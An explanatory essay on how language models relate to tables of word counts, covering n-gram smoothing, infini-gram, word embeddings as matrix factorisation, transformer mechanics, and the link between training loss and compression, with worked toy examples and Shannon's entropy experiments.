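# How large language models compress the statistics of text, and why their internals are hard to inspect

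## From a table of counts to a trained network

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. To write, it picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and predicts again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace the idea of predicting text to Claude Shannon and others, who formalised word prediction around 1950. Jurafsky and Martin credit the term "language model" to Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which worked on speech recognition between 1975 and 1985 and predicted words from counts of word sequences.

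Counts are easy to understand, and anyone who doubts one can go back to the text and count again. The neural networks that replaced them predict text far better. These networks also consist of numbers, often billions, but a single number generally doesn't correspond to any particular sentence in the text. Researchers have tried in several ways, with mixed success, to determine how far such a network is still a compressed table of counts, and how much of the answer can be found by looking inside it.

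### Counting

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens, three of them for *Trägheit* ("inertia"). The context is the sequence of tokens before the one the model is predicting. For any context, the model returns a conditional distribution, P(next token | context), where the bar means "given". This is a list of nonnegative numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, that sum to 1.

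The most direct way to get such a distribution is to count. For example, a corpus (a body of text) might consist of the three sentences "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat". If each word is a token and the context is only the previous word, a contingency table has a row for every context and a column for every possible next token. Each cell holds the number of times that token followed that context.

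| Context | the | cat | dog | sat | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Dividing each cell by the total of its row turns the counts into probabilities. The row for "cat" contains one "sat" and one "ran", so P(sat | cat) = 1/2. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For "the cat sat", that is 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The other two sentences also get 1/3 each, which leaves nothing for any other sentence. Even "the dog ran" gets probability zero, because the cell for "ran" in the row for "dog" is empty.

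Most readers of English would guess that if cats run, dogs do too, but a table of counts can't make that inference. In *Lecture 7*, a set of course notes on neural networks, Grosse attributes this to the table storing each probability in exactly one cell, so what the corpus shows about cats stays in the row for cats. In his example, a sentence about a cat that got squashed in the garden on Friday should make a sentence about a dog flattened in the yard on Monday more probable, but in a table it doesn't. Longer contexts make the problem worse because each added word multiplies the number of rows. Grosse concedes that the bare table is something of a straw man, since researchers have found clever ways to fill in the zeros, but filling them in still doesn't apply what the text shows about cats to dogs.

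### A function with adjustable numbers

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, started from the same difficulty, that a test sentence will probably differ from every sentence in the training text. They proposed learning a representation of each word that it partly shares with similar words, so that one training sentence carries information about many others. They replaced the table with a function that takes any context of the permitted length, seen or unseen, and returns a distribution over the next token. The function's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights.

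Grosse illustrates the sharing with a small hand-made scheme. He describes "students", "colleges" and "legislators" by attributes such as academic, political, person and plural, and gives each attribute an effect on the probability of the words that may follow. The plural attribute raises the probability of "are" after every plural noun, including nouns that never preceded "are" in the corpus. A real network instead learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word during training, and the numbers need not match any attribute a person would name.

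To turn such vectors into probabilities, the network first computes a score for every token, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the final values are positive and sum to 1. *Large Language Models*, a January 2026 draft chapter of the same textbook, applies this to the context "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary reduced to four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

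Suppose the function uses a single set of five scores for both animals in the cat-and-dog corpus, so that "cat" and "dog" as contexts always lead to the same distribution. The closest fit to the corpus then pools the two rows, giving "sat" 2/3 and "ran" 1/3 after either animal. "The dog ran" now has probability 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, although the corpus does not contain it.

### The loss, and how training lowers it

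Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. For language models this is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens w₁, w₂, …, w_T it is

L = −(1/T) × [ log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_T | w₁ … w_T₋₁) ]

A token adds nothing to the loss when the model gave it a probability of 1. A probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a probability near zero adds a very large amount. For "the cat sat", the counted table gave 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so the loss is (0 + 0.41 + 0.69) / 3, or about 0.37 per token. For "the dog ran", the table's loss is infinite because it gave one token a probability of zero. The loss can also measure how far a model compresses a text.

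The pooled model has a loss of about 0.73 on "the dog ran", which is poor but finite. On the three training sentences, its average loss per token is 0.42, which is worse than the table's 0.37. With contexts of a given length, no set of probabilities has a lower loss on a corpus than the corpus's own relative frequencies, so by the training objective the table, even with its zero, is the better model of these three sentences. The pooled model gives "ran" a sensible probability after "dog" because it has to use the same numbers for both animals. A network with enough parameters to treat the two animals separately could push P(ran | dog) back towards zero if it were trained for long enough on only these sentences.

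Counting cannot find the best parameters of a large network, so developers use gradient descent. They start with arbitrary values, run the network on a batch of text and compute the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every parameter at once, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. Each parameter moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything. *Large Language Models* describes how the network gets the true preceding text as context at every position, even where its last prediction was wrong.

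Suppose the five scores shared by the pooled animals all start at zero, so that each word has probability 0.20, and the next training example in the toy corpus is "ran" after "cat". The rule raises the score for "ran" in proportion to 0.80, the amount by which its probability falls short of 1, and lowers each of the other four scores in proportion to that word's probability, 0.20. With a step size of 1, which is large but makes the arithmetic easy, P(ran | cat) rises from 0.20 to 0.40. P(ran | dog) rises by the same amount because it is computed from the same scores. Training a large model consists of a great many such adjustments to all of its parameters, and the final values result from these adjustments, not from a programmer's choices.

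### Once through a transformer

The function in nearly all current language models is a transformer, a network design from 2017. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain transformers in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* using the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" means the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would mean the road. A good prediction after "it" therefore depends on words several places back.

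The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector looked up in a large matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. In the original transformer, this vector had 512 numbers. In the simplest design, the network then adds a second vector for the token's position, since word order matters. From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) treats this running vector as a channel called the residual stream. Every later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in.

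Attention moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "it", the network multiplies its query with the key of every token up to and including "it", number by number, and sums the products. This gives one score per token:

score(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original design. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the network multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. If "chicken" and "road" have high weights, the stream at "it" now contains information from both. Tokens further to the right get a weight of zero, since otherwise the network could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it. The original transformer ran eight of these operations, called heads,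 side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices.

The feed-forward layer comes next and processes each position separately. In the original transformer, it has 2,048 units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own weights, sums the products, and adds a constant. In the original design, it outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A second matrix converts the 2,048 outputs back into a vector of 512 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream.

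An attention layer and a feed-forward layer, with some rescaling of the vectors to keep training stable, make one block. The smallest version of GPT-3 has 12 blocks and the largest has 96, and some later models have more. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the stream represents the current token in the early blocks and usually the next token by the last ones. The network then compares the final vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to compute the scores, and the softmax turns them into P(next token | context).

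These operations use only addition, multiplication, division, roots and exponentials, with a few comparisons against zero. A block with the original dimensions has about 3.1 million parameters, two thirds of them in the feed-forward layer.

### What changes when the model runs

The numbers described so far are of two kinds, parameters and activations. Parameters are the contents of the matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every user and every text. Activations are what the network computes from a particular input: the vectors in the stream, the attention weights, and the outputs of the neurons. They differ for every context, and even a context of ten tokens produces 20,480 neuron activations in one block of the original size.

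A prompt changes no parameters. Jurafsky and Martin point out that when a model learns a new task from a few examples in the prompt, what it learned disappears when the conversation ends, because only the context and the activations changed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, says that the parameters hold a general procedure from training, and the activations hold what that procedure has extracted from the current prompt. This picture is helpful, but it assumes there is a procedure one could describe.

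### What the developers have, and what they lack

A model's developers know its full architecture because they wrote the code. They also have the training text, chose the loss, and can print every parameter and record every activation for any input. Outsiders often have less information. Jurafsky and Martin note that the training of closed models is not public. But for an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, anyone with enough storage can download all 405 billion parameters.

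The inventory does not include a description of the computation that the weights carry out. Jurafsky and Martin list "The square root of 4 is 2" among the sentences from which a model could learn something, and they suggest that a system could learn mathematics from it. It might, but it could lower its loss on that sentence just as much by storing the string. The toy corpus has the same ambiguity. A model that keeps separate rows for "cat" and "dog", but happens to have 2/3 and 1/3 in both, gives every sentence the same probability as the pooled model without any shared treatment of animals. Looking at the parameters is enough to tell these two models apart when there are ten scores, but not when there are 405 billion parameters. Knowing the architecture, the data and the loss doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, since all of them are compatible with many different computations.

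### After the first stage

All of this describes pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict ordinary text. A model at that stage may respond to a request with a reasonable continuation of the text instead of doing what was asked. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, an early GPT model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and responded, "The small dog crossed the road."

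Developers therefore train the model further before they release it. In instruction tuning, they train it on instructions paired with good responses, using the same cross-entropy loss but counting only the response tokens. In preference alignment, a person or another model marks the better of two responses, and training shifts probability towards it. The preferred response can still be false, as is one dataset's preferred answer to whether ketchup is a smoothie. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model works through problems in mathematics and other subjects where a program can check the answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make correct responses more likely.

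After these stages, the released model still produces one token at a time from a distribution, but its probabilities no longer estimate how a text from the web would continue. Comparing the model to a table of counts from web text is therefore much more accurate for the pretrained model than for the assistant people talk to.

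## Counting studies: how far explicit tables go

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon imitated English by hand, using only letter and word frequencies. His alphabet had 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. When every symbol was equally likely, he got strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". When each letter depended on the two before it, he got "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS GROCID", which is mostly pronounceable. He then chose whole words, each by how often it follows the word before. That sample begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

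Shannon noticed that his samples read reasonably well over about twice the range that the counts covered. The last sample used only pairs of words, yet stretches of four or more words from it would fit into ordinary sentences. For most of the samples, he used a book instead of building a table. To continue from a word, he opened the book at random, read until he found that word, and copied the one after it. Then he turned to another page and looked for the word he had just copied. Common successors were more likely to be copied, so he didn't need to count them. He stopped at pairs of words because the labour became "enormous" at the next stage.

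### How big the table gets

Computers now do the counting, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and contexts of four tokens, the table has (10⁵)⁴ = 10²⁰ rows and 10⁵ columns, or 10²⁵ cells. A corpus of 5 trillion tokens contains at most 5 × 10¹² runs of five tokens, so even if no run occurred twice, there would be about two trillion empty cells for each filled one.

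A program doesn't have to store empty cells. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the filled part of a five-token table at 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, which fits on a few disks. The main problem is that many of the empty cells stand for good English that the corpus happens not to contain. Counting even single words takes a lot of text. *using google as language model* (Yuret, 2006) estimates that a typical English noun makes up between one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 words. To see a noun at the rarer end of that range 1,000 times, one needs about 50 million words, or 250 novels of typical length. Any particular run of five words that includes the noun is much rarer.

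### Filling the empty cells

One repair is backoff. If the corpus has no example of a word after the full context, the model drops the most distant word of the context and tries again. Heafield's lecture slides, *N-Gram Language Modelling including Feed-Forward NNs*, illustrate this with the rare name "Ugrasena". The phrase "in the Ugrasena" never occurs in his example, so the table gives "Ugrasena" a probability of zero after "in the". But "the Ugrasena" occurs about twice for every billion occurrences of "the", and backoff uses that frequency instead.

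A match on a shorter context is weaker evidence, so backoff applies a penalty. The simplest version, Stupid Backoff, multiplies the word's frequency by 0.4 for each context word it drops. In another of Heafield's examples, "few" follows "is one of the" in 5 of 12 cases, so its score is 0.42. "Periwinkle" never follows those four words, or the last three or two of them. It does follow "the" 3 times in 1,000, so its score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.003, or about 0.0002.

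These scores are not quite probabilities, because they add up to more than 1. The scores of the words that did follow "is one of the" already total 1, and each backed-off word adds a little more. To get a proper distribution, the model has to lower the scores of the words that followed the phrase, which is called discounting, and give that probability to the words that didn't.

Interpolation goes further and mixes in the shorter contexts every time, including when the full context has a count. Heafield works through a case with a vocabulary of ten words:

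- "Of" has 0.1 from its own counts, plus a weight of 0.1 times the uniform probability of 1/10, which makes 0.11.
- After "one", it has 0.2 from the counts plus 0.3 × 0.11, which makes 0.233.
- After "are one", it has 0.4 from the counts plus 0.2 × 0.233, which makes 0.447.

The weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 are the shares of probability that discounting freed at each level. A long context is specific but usually has few examples, so the shorter contexts help make the estimate more stable.

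In 1995, Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney pointed out that the shorter contexts need a different kind of count. In the usual classroom example, "Francisco" may be common in a newspaper corpus, but it nearly always comes after "San". Suppose it occurs 500 times, always after "San", while "glasses" occurs 200 times after 120 different words. The model has to complete "I can't read without my new", and the corpus has neither word after "new". Backing off to plain frequency makes "Francisco" two and a half times as probable as "glasses". Kneser-Ney smoothing instead counts how many different words came before each candidate, which makes "glasses" 120 times as probable as "Francisco". The row for "San" still predicts "Francisco" as strongly as before. The shorter context matters only where the longer one has little data, so its counts should reflect how readily a word appears after new words.

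For example, in the toy corpus "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat", "ran" never follows "dog". With a discount of 0.75, "sat" keeps 0.25 of its single count after "dog". The other 0.75 is split among all five words in proportion to the number of different predecessors each has, counting the start of a sentence as one. "Sat" has two predecessors and the other four words have one each. So after "dog", "sat" gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/6 = 0.5, and "ran" gets 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.125.

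The zero is gone, but "the", "cat" and "dog" also get 0.125 after "dog", so the smoothed table gives "the dog ran" the same probability as "the dog the". "Ran" gets this probability only because it is in the vocabulary; the fact that cats run plays no part. A larger corpus would separate these candidates only by how many different words each one combines with.

Heafield also points out that an unfamiliar word just before the word being predicted can make the rest of the context useless. After "in the Ugrasena", a good guess for the next word might be "kingdom". Backoff drops the earliest words first, so it discards "in the" before the rare name, and the model is left with only the overall frequency of "kingdom".

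### Counting the web

With more text, fewer of the cells that matter are empty, so the quality of the repair might matter less. Brants, Popat and colleagues tested this at Google in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007). The "large language models" of their title were tables of up to 300 billion n-grams (runs of n tokens), built from counts on up to 2 trillion tokens.

The system was built for translation. In a 2008 patent application for it, Brants and colleagues describe how a translator looks for the English sentence e that maximises P(e) × P(f | e), where f is the foreign sentence. The language model supplies P(e), which measures how plausible e is as English, while P(f | e) measures how well e matches f. Heafield's slides give the example of the French phrase "présidente de la Chambre des représentants". "Chambre" can mean a bedroom, so the translator needs a language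 model to determine that "House of Representatives" is the more likely phrase.

Brants and colleagues introduced Stupid Backoff in this paper because it took little enough computation to run on that much data. They found that its quality approached that of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the text grew. More text also improved translation. In their Arabic-English experiments, each doubling of the news text added about half a point to the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 100. Each doubling of general web text helped less.

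So explicit tables keep improving with scale, at least on this task. But a constant gain per doubling means that each further gain requires twice as much text as the last. The contexts also stayed short. Liu and colleagues describe this model as the largest n-gram table up to 2024, and it counted runs of only five tokens. Builders of such tables also tended to discard rare runs to save space. When Google published counts from a trillion tokens in 2006, it left out every run that occurred fewer than 40 times.

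### Infini-gram: searching the text instead

Infini-gram does without the stored table, and in this respect it resembles Shannon's method with the book. It keeps the whole corpus and finds the matching passages when it needs a count. To do that quickly, it uses a suffix array, which is a list of all positions in the text, sorted alphabetically by what comes after them. Written in one line, the toy corpus is "the cat sat the cat ran the dog sat", with positions 1 to 9. Its suffix array looks like this:

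| Rank | Position | Text from that position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | cat ran the dog sat |
| 2 | 2 | cat sat the cat ran … |
| 3 | 8 | dog sat |
| 4 | 6 | ran the dog sat |
| 5 | 9 | sat |
| 6 | 3 | sat the cat ran … |
| 7 | 4 | the cat ran the dog … |
| 8 | 1 | the cat sat the cat … |
| 9 | 7 | the dog sat |

All occurrences of a run are now next to each other. "The" takes up ranks 7 to 9, so it occurs three times, and "the cat" takes up ranks 7 and 8, so it occurs twice. That gives P(cat | the) = 2/3, the same as in the counted table. The program only needs the first and last rank, which it finds by repeatedly halving the list. For a trillion tokens, that takes about 40 steps, and the length of the run makes almost no difference.

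The index takes 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for the position. For 1.4 trillion tokens, it takes 10 terabytes and covers runs of every length. A table of five-token runs alone would need about three times as much space. Liu and colleagues built the index in two days on a single machine with 128 processor cores. Counting a run takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Their combined indexes cover 5 trillion tokens, and they calculate that the equivalent table would have at least 2 quadrillion entries.

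Because length is nearly free, the model can use the longest context that has a match. It takes the end of the prompt, extends it backwards as far as the corpus still contains it word for word, and divides two counts:

P(next token | prompt) = count(longest match + next token) / count(longest match)

For example, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times in their corpus, and "Approach" follows it every time. Ordinary backoff shortens the context whenever the next token never follows it in the corpus, whereas infini-gram shortens it only when the context itself never occurs. Infini-gram's probabilities therefore sum to 1 without discounting. But a token that never followed the longest match gets a probability of zero, so the model's loss on almost any real text would be infinite, and Liu and colleagues didn't try to compute it.

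The Infini-gram paper measured accuracy instead, on human-written text from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other documents. The test used a 360-billion-token index of the Pile's training part, not the full 5 trillion tokens. The researchers first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents, so that the model couldn't find the test text in its corpus. A prediction counted as correct when the model gave the true next token a probability above 0.5. Infini-gram was correct for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a model that used runs of five tokens from the same data.

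Accuracy varied widely around the average. It was above 75% where the match was at least 15 tokens long, but half of all predictions relied on matches of about six tokens or fewer. For slightly more than half of the tokens, the corpus contained only one continuation of the longest match, and that continuation was right 75% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 47%, accuracy on the remaining tokens must have been below 20%. This is partly a result of the scoring rule, since a token rarely has a probability above 0.5 when the corpus contains several continuations. Infini-gram was good at predicting the rest of a word, common phrases, and the second half of names such as "Trinity College". It was much worse at predicting the first token of a name, which tends to depend on what the passage is about.

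When no long match exists, infini-gram is an n-gram model with a short context. It predicts from whatever followed the last two or three tokens anywhere in the corpus and ignores the rest of the prompt, however informative. The match must also be an unbroken run of tokens ending at the last one in the prompt, so "in the Ugrasena kingdom" causes the same problem as it did for backoff. A passage that says the same thing in different words also doesn't count as a match.

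### Mixing a table with a network

Neural models are strongest in these cases, so Liu and colleagues combined the two. The mixture weights infini-gram's probability by λ and the network's by 1 − λ, with a separate λ for contexts that have only one known continuation. They report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens has a perplexity of k, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1. The last column of the table below gives the share of the gap between the neural model's perplexity and 1 that the mixture closed on the Pile's test set.

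| Network | Corpus searched | Network alone | Mixture | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Pile | 22.86 | 13.58 | 42% |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | Pile | 6.51 | 5.85 | 12% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | Pile | 4.65 | 4.20 | 12% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | Pile and RedPajama | 4.65 | 3.95 | 19% |

(The Llama models split text into different tokens from the other two, so perplexities aren't comparable between the two groups.) With both corpora, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 reached 4.42, beating the 70-billion-parameter version without the counts. The GPT-J result is probably the most interesting for compression. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, the same text that infini-gram was searching, yet the counts still improved its predictions. Training had therefore left some usable statistics of the text out of GPT-J's 6.7 billion parameters.

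It is less clear how much of this would carry over to new text. On Wikipedia articles that appeared after both corpora, between April and August 2023, the simple mixture closed between 0% and 6% of the gap for Llama-2 13B. Using a second model to choose λ separately for each token closed 3% to 20%. The gains on the Pile also came almost entirely from documents of the same kind as the test text. When Liu and colleagues used the mixture to generate text, infini-gram sometimes proposed completely irrelevant tokens that made the text digress. They concluded that infini-gram wasn't ready to replace a neural model.

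### From counts to vectors

The network that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2003 computes its predictions from learned word vectors instead of looking up counts in a table. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 words, each vector has 100 numbers, and a middle layer of 500 units takes the vectors of the four preceding words as input. The vectors take 10 million parameters, the connections into the middle layer 200,000, and the connections from there to the 100,000 possible outputs 50 million. The total is about 60 million, while a table covering the same context would need 10²⁵ cells. Another word of context would multiply the size of the table by 100,000 but add only 50,000 parameters to the network.

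Bengio and colleagues reported a perplexity about 24% lower than the best n-gram model's on the Brown corpus, which has roughly a million words, and about 8% lower on a larger news corpus. This is what one would expect if sharing helps most where counts are sparsest, although two corpora are limited evidence.

In 2014, *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, clarified how such vectors relate to counts. It analysed word2vec, a Google program that learns word vectors from text. The version they studied learns to tell real pairs of nearby words from made-up ones, rather than to predict the next word. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the main word in a pair and one for when it is the neighbour. A pair's score is the dot product of the main word's first vector and the neighbour's second vector, calculated by multiplying them number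 by number and adding the results. For each real pair, the program makes k false ones by pairing the main word with randomly picked neighbours. Training raises the scores of real pairs and lowers those of false ones.

If the text has D pairs in total, a pair of words w and c appears n(w, c) times among the real pairs and about k × n(w) × n(c) / D times among the false ones. The score that best separates real from false is the logarithm of the ratio of these two numbers:

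score(w, c) = log [ n(w, c) × D / (n(w) × n(c)) ] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. For a pair that occurs eight times as often as chance, with k = 5, the score is 2.08 − 1.61 = 0.47. Everything on the right-hand side comes from a table of counts, so the program is approximating a table without building it. Factorisation means reproducing a large matrix as the product of two smaller ones.

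For 100,000 words, the full table has 10⁵ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁰ cells. Two sets of 100,000 vectors, with 300 numbers per vector, have 2 × 10⁵ × 300 = 6 × 10⁷ numbers, about 170 times fewer. This ratio somewhat overstates the saving, since most of the cells are empty and a program could skip them. The formula is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every cell separately. Vectors of 300 numbers are too short for that, so their scores are a compromise between cells. Levy and Goldberg also factorised a version of the table directly with standard linear algebra. Their vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on judging which words are similar, but worse on analogies.

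### What happens to the cell

The compromise is what produces generalisation, and the toy corpus is small enough to show how. Give "cat", "dog", "sat" and "ran" a single number each, and let the product of two numbers stand for the count. The closest fit, by squared error, is 1.08 for "cat" and "sat" and 0.67 for "dog" and "ran":

| | sat | ran |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.17 (count 1) | 0.72 (count 1) |
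| dog | 0.72 (count 1) | 0.45 (count 0) |

The empty cell now holds 0.45. The number for "dog" must be positive because of "sat", and the number for "ran" must be positive because of "cat", so their product can't be zero. The text about cats now changes the prediction for dogs, which no amount of smoothing achieved. The same constraint also makes the other three values somewhat wrong.

These four numbers don't show how often "ran" followed "dog" in the corpus. In the table, that count has its own cell, labelled by row and column. In the factorised version, the 0.67 for "dog" affects its products with both verbs, and all four counts together determine its value. With 300 numbers per word and 100,000 words, each number in the vector for "dog" contributes to 100,000 cells, and each cell depends on 600 numbers. Changing one number in that vector to correct a single cell would disturb all the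 other cells in the row for "dog".

The individual numbers also have no fixed meaning. Doubling the numbers for "cat" and "dog" and halving those for "sat" and "ran" leaves all four products the same. Longer vectors allow many more such changes, because rotating them all together doesn't change any score. Two sets of vectors can therefore give identical predictions and have no number in common.

Multiplying out all 10¹⁰ pairs recovers word2vec's approximate table. But the network of Bengio and colleagues computes one row of its table per run, so with 100,000 words and four words of context, writing out the whole table would take 10²⁰ runs.

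## Compression theory: what the training loss measures

The cross-entropy loss penalizes bad predictions, but it is also, apart from a constant factor, the average number of bits per token needed to store a text with the model's help. A model that predicts a text better can therefore fit it into a smaller file. Compressed size gives a common scale for comparing neural networks, tables of counts, people and programs like gzip.

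### From probabilities to bits

A bit is one binary digit. Three bits can form eight different codes, so if eight tokens are equally likely, each can have a code of three bits. If some tokens are more common, it pays to give them shorter codes, but short codes use up room. If "0" stands for "the", no other code can begin with 0, because the reader couldn't tell the two apart. That one code takes up half of all possible strings of bits. In general, a code of ℓ bits takes up a fraction 2^−ℓ of them, and the fractions can't add up to more than 1. Probabilities add up to 1 as well, so the natural choice is to give a token with probability p a fraction p of the strings. Setting 2^−ℓ = p gives

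ℓ = −log₂ p

A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, a token with probability 1/8 costs three, and a certain token costs nothing.

This choice also gives the shortest average code if the probabilities are right. Suppose "sat" and "ran" each follow "cat" half the time. A model that gives both 1/2 needs one bit per word. A model that gives "sat" 3/4 needs only 0.42 bits for "sat" but 2 for "ran", or 1.21 on average. The minimum, here 1 bit, is the entropy of the text, and Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code has a lower average. The wrong probabilities add 0.21 bits, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The cross-entropy is the entropy plus this divergence, here 1.21 bits.

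Training software usually computes the loss with natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. In the toy corpus, the counted table gave "the cat sat" a probability of 1/3, so encoding it takes 1.58 bits. Encoding "the dog ran" takes 3.17 bits with the pooled model, but the table has no code for it because it assigns that sentence a probability of zero.

### Arithmetic coding

No single token can have a code of 0.42 bits. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids the problem by encoding the entire text as one number. Suppose the text is "the dog barked", and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn.

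- The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all tokens in the vocabulary, in proportion to their probabilities. "The" gets the lower half, from 0 to 1/2.
- It divides this half again, using the model's probabilities after "the". If "dog" gets the third quarter of it, the new interval runs from 1/4 to 3/8.
- It divides that interval using the probabilities after "the dog". If "barked" gets the last eighth, the final interval runs from 23/64 to 24/64.

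The final interval is 1/64 wide, which is the product of the three probabilities. In binary, 23/64 is 0.010111, and every number that begins with these six digits lies inside the interval. The coder stores 010111, which is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

The receiver decodes the number by running the same model. The number lies in the lower half, so the first token is "the". The receiver gives "the" to the model, gets the next set of probabilities, and sees that the number falls in the part that belongs to "dog". When the probabilities aren't powers of 1/2, rounding adds only a bit or two for the whole text.

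The equivalence also means that a compressor can be used as a predictor. If adding a certain character makes a compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that character a probability of 1/8. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used gzip in this way to continue half-finished images, with very noisy results.

### People as predictors

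Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so nobody can compute its entropy directly. If all 27 symbols in Shannon's alphabet were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Counts of three-letter runs lower the estimate to about 3.1 bits, and Shannon had no tables for longer runs. His 1951 paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, used people instead of tables, because speakers of a language know much about its statistics without having counted anything.

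In one of Shannon's experiments, a volunteer guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and learned the right answer after each guess. The volunteer got 89 of 129 symbols right. Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash in place of each correctly guessed symbol. An identical twin of the volunteer, who would make exactly the same guesses, could restore the full text from this version. In arithmetic coding with a language model, the model takes the place of the twin.

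In a second version, the volunteer kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. For a passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight symbols took more than five guesses. The text can be recovered from these counts, so its entropy can't exceed theirs, which gives an upper bound. The lower bound is the smallest entropy that could produce the same frequencies of counts. With 100 letters of context, volunteers were right on the first guess 80% of the time, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

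The samples were small, and Shannon had proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, though rough calculations led him to think it would hold for people too. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) adds that guessing only ranks the letters, whereas a language model has to estimate their probabilities. Two models that rank "e" above "a" would make the same guesses even if one gives "e" 51% and the other 99%, but their code lengths would be very different. Still, the estimates have held up fairly well. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) estimates about 1.20 bits per character for Ukrainian and cites a 2019 result of 1.22 for English, although both experiments were online and some participants cheated.

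Early models that counted word sequences predicted text less well than people did. In the early 1990s, a model based on three-word sequences in 583 million words of text needed 1.75 bits per character on the Brown corpus. Neural models do better. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports results for four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, tested on web pages. With 100 characters of context, their code lengths were within Shannon's bounds. The code lengths kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off.

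A table of five-token runs could not benefit from text that far back. But the models may benefit without using specific long-distance connections. Scheibner and his co-authors point out that a longer context also helps a model determine what kind of text it is reading, which could improve every later prediction a little. Part of the decline could also reflect which texts the models had seen in training. However, by counting pairs of characters in the text itself, without any model, the researchers found weak correlations between characters thousands of positions apart, so the text does contain long-range patterns that a model could use.

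### Files of text, pictures and speech

Delétang and colleagues compared language models with standard compressors on one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. They converted the images and audio into characters so that the language models could process them. The language models could only work on 2,048 bytes at a time, while the standard compressors in this table could use the whole file. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of the original.

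| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

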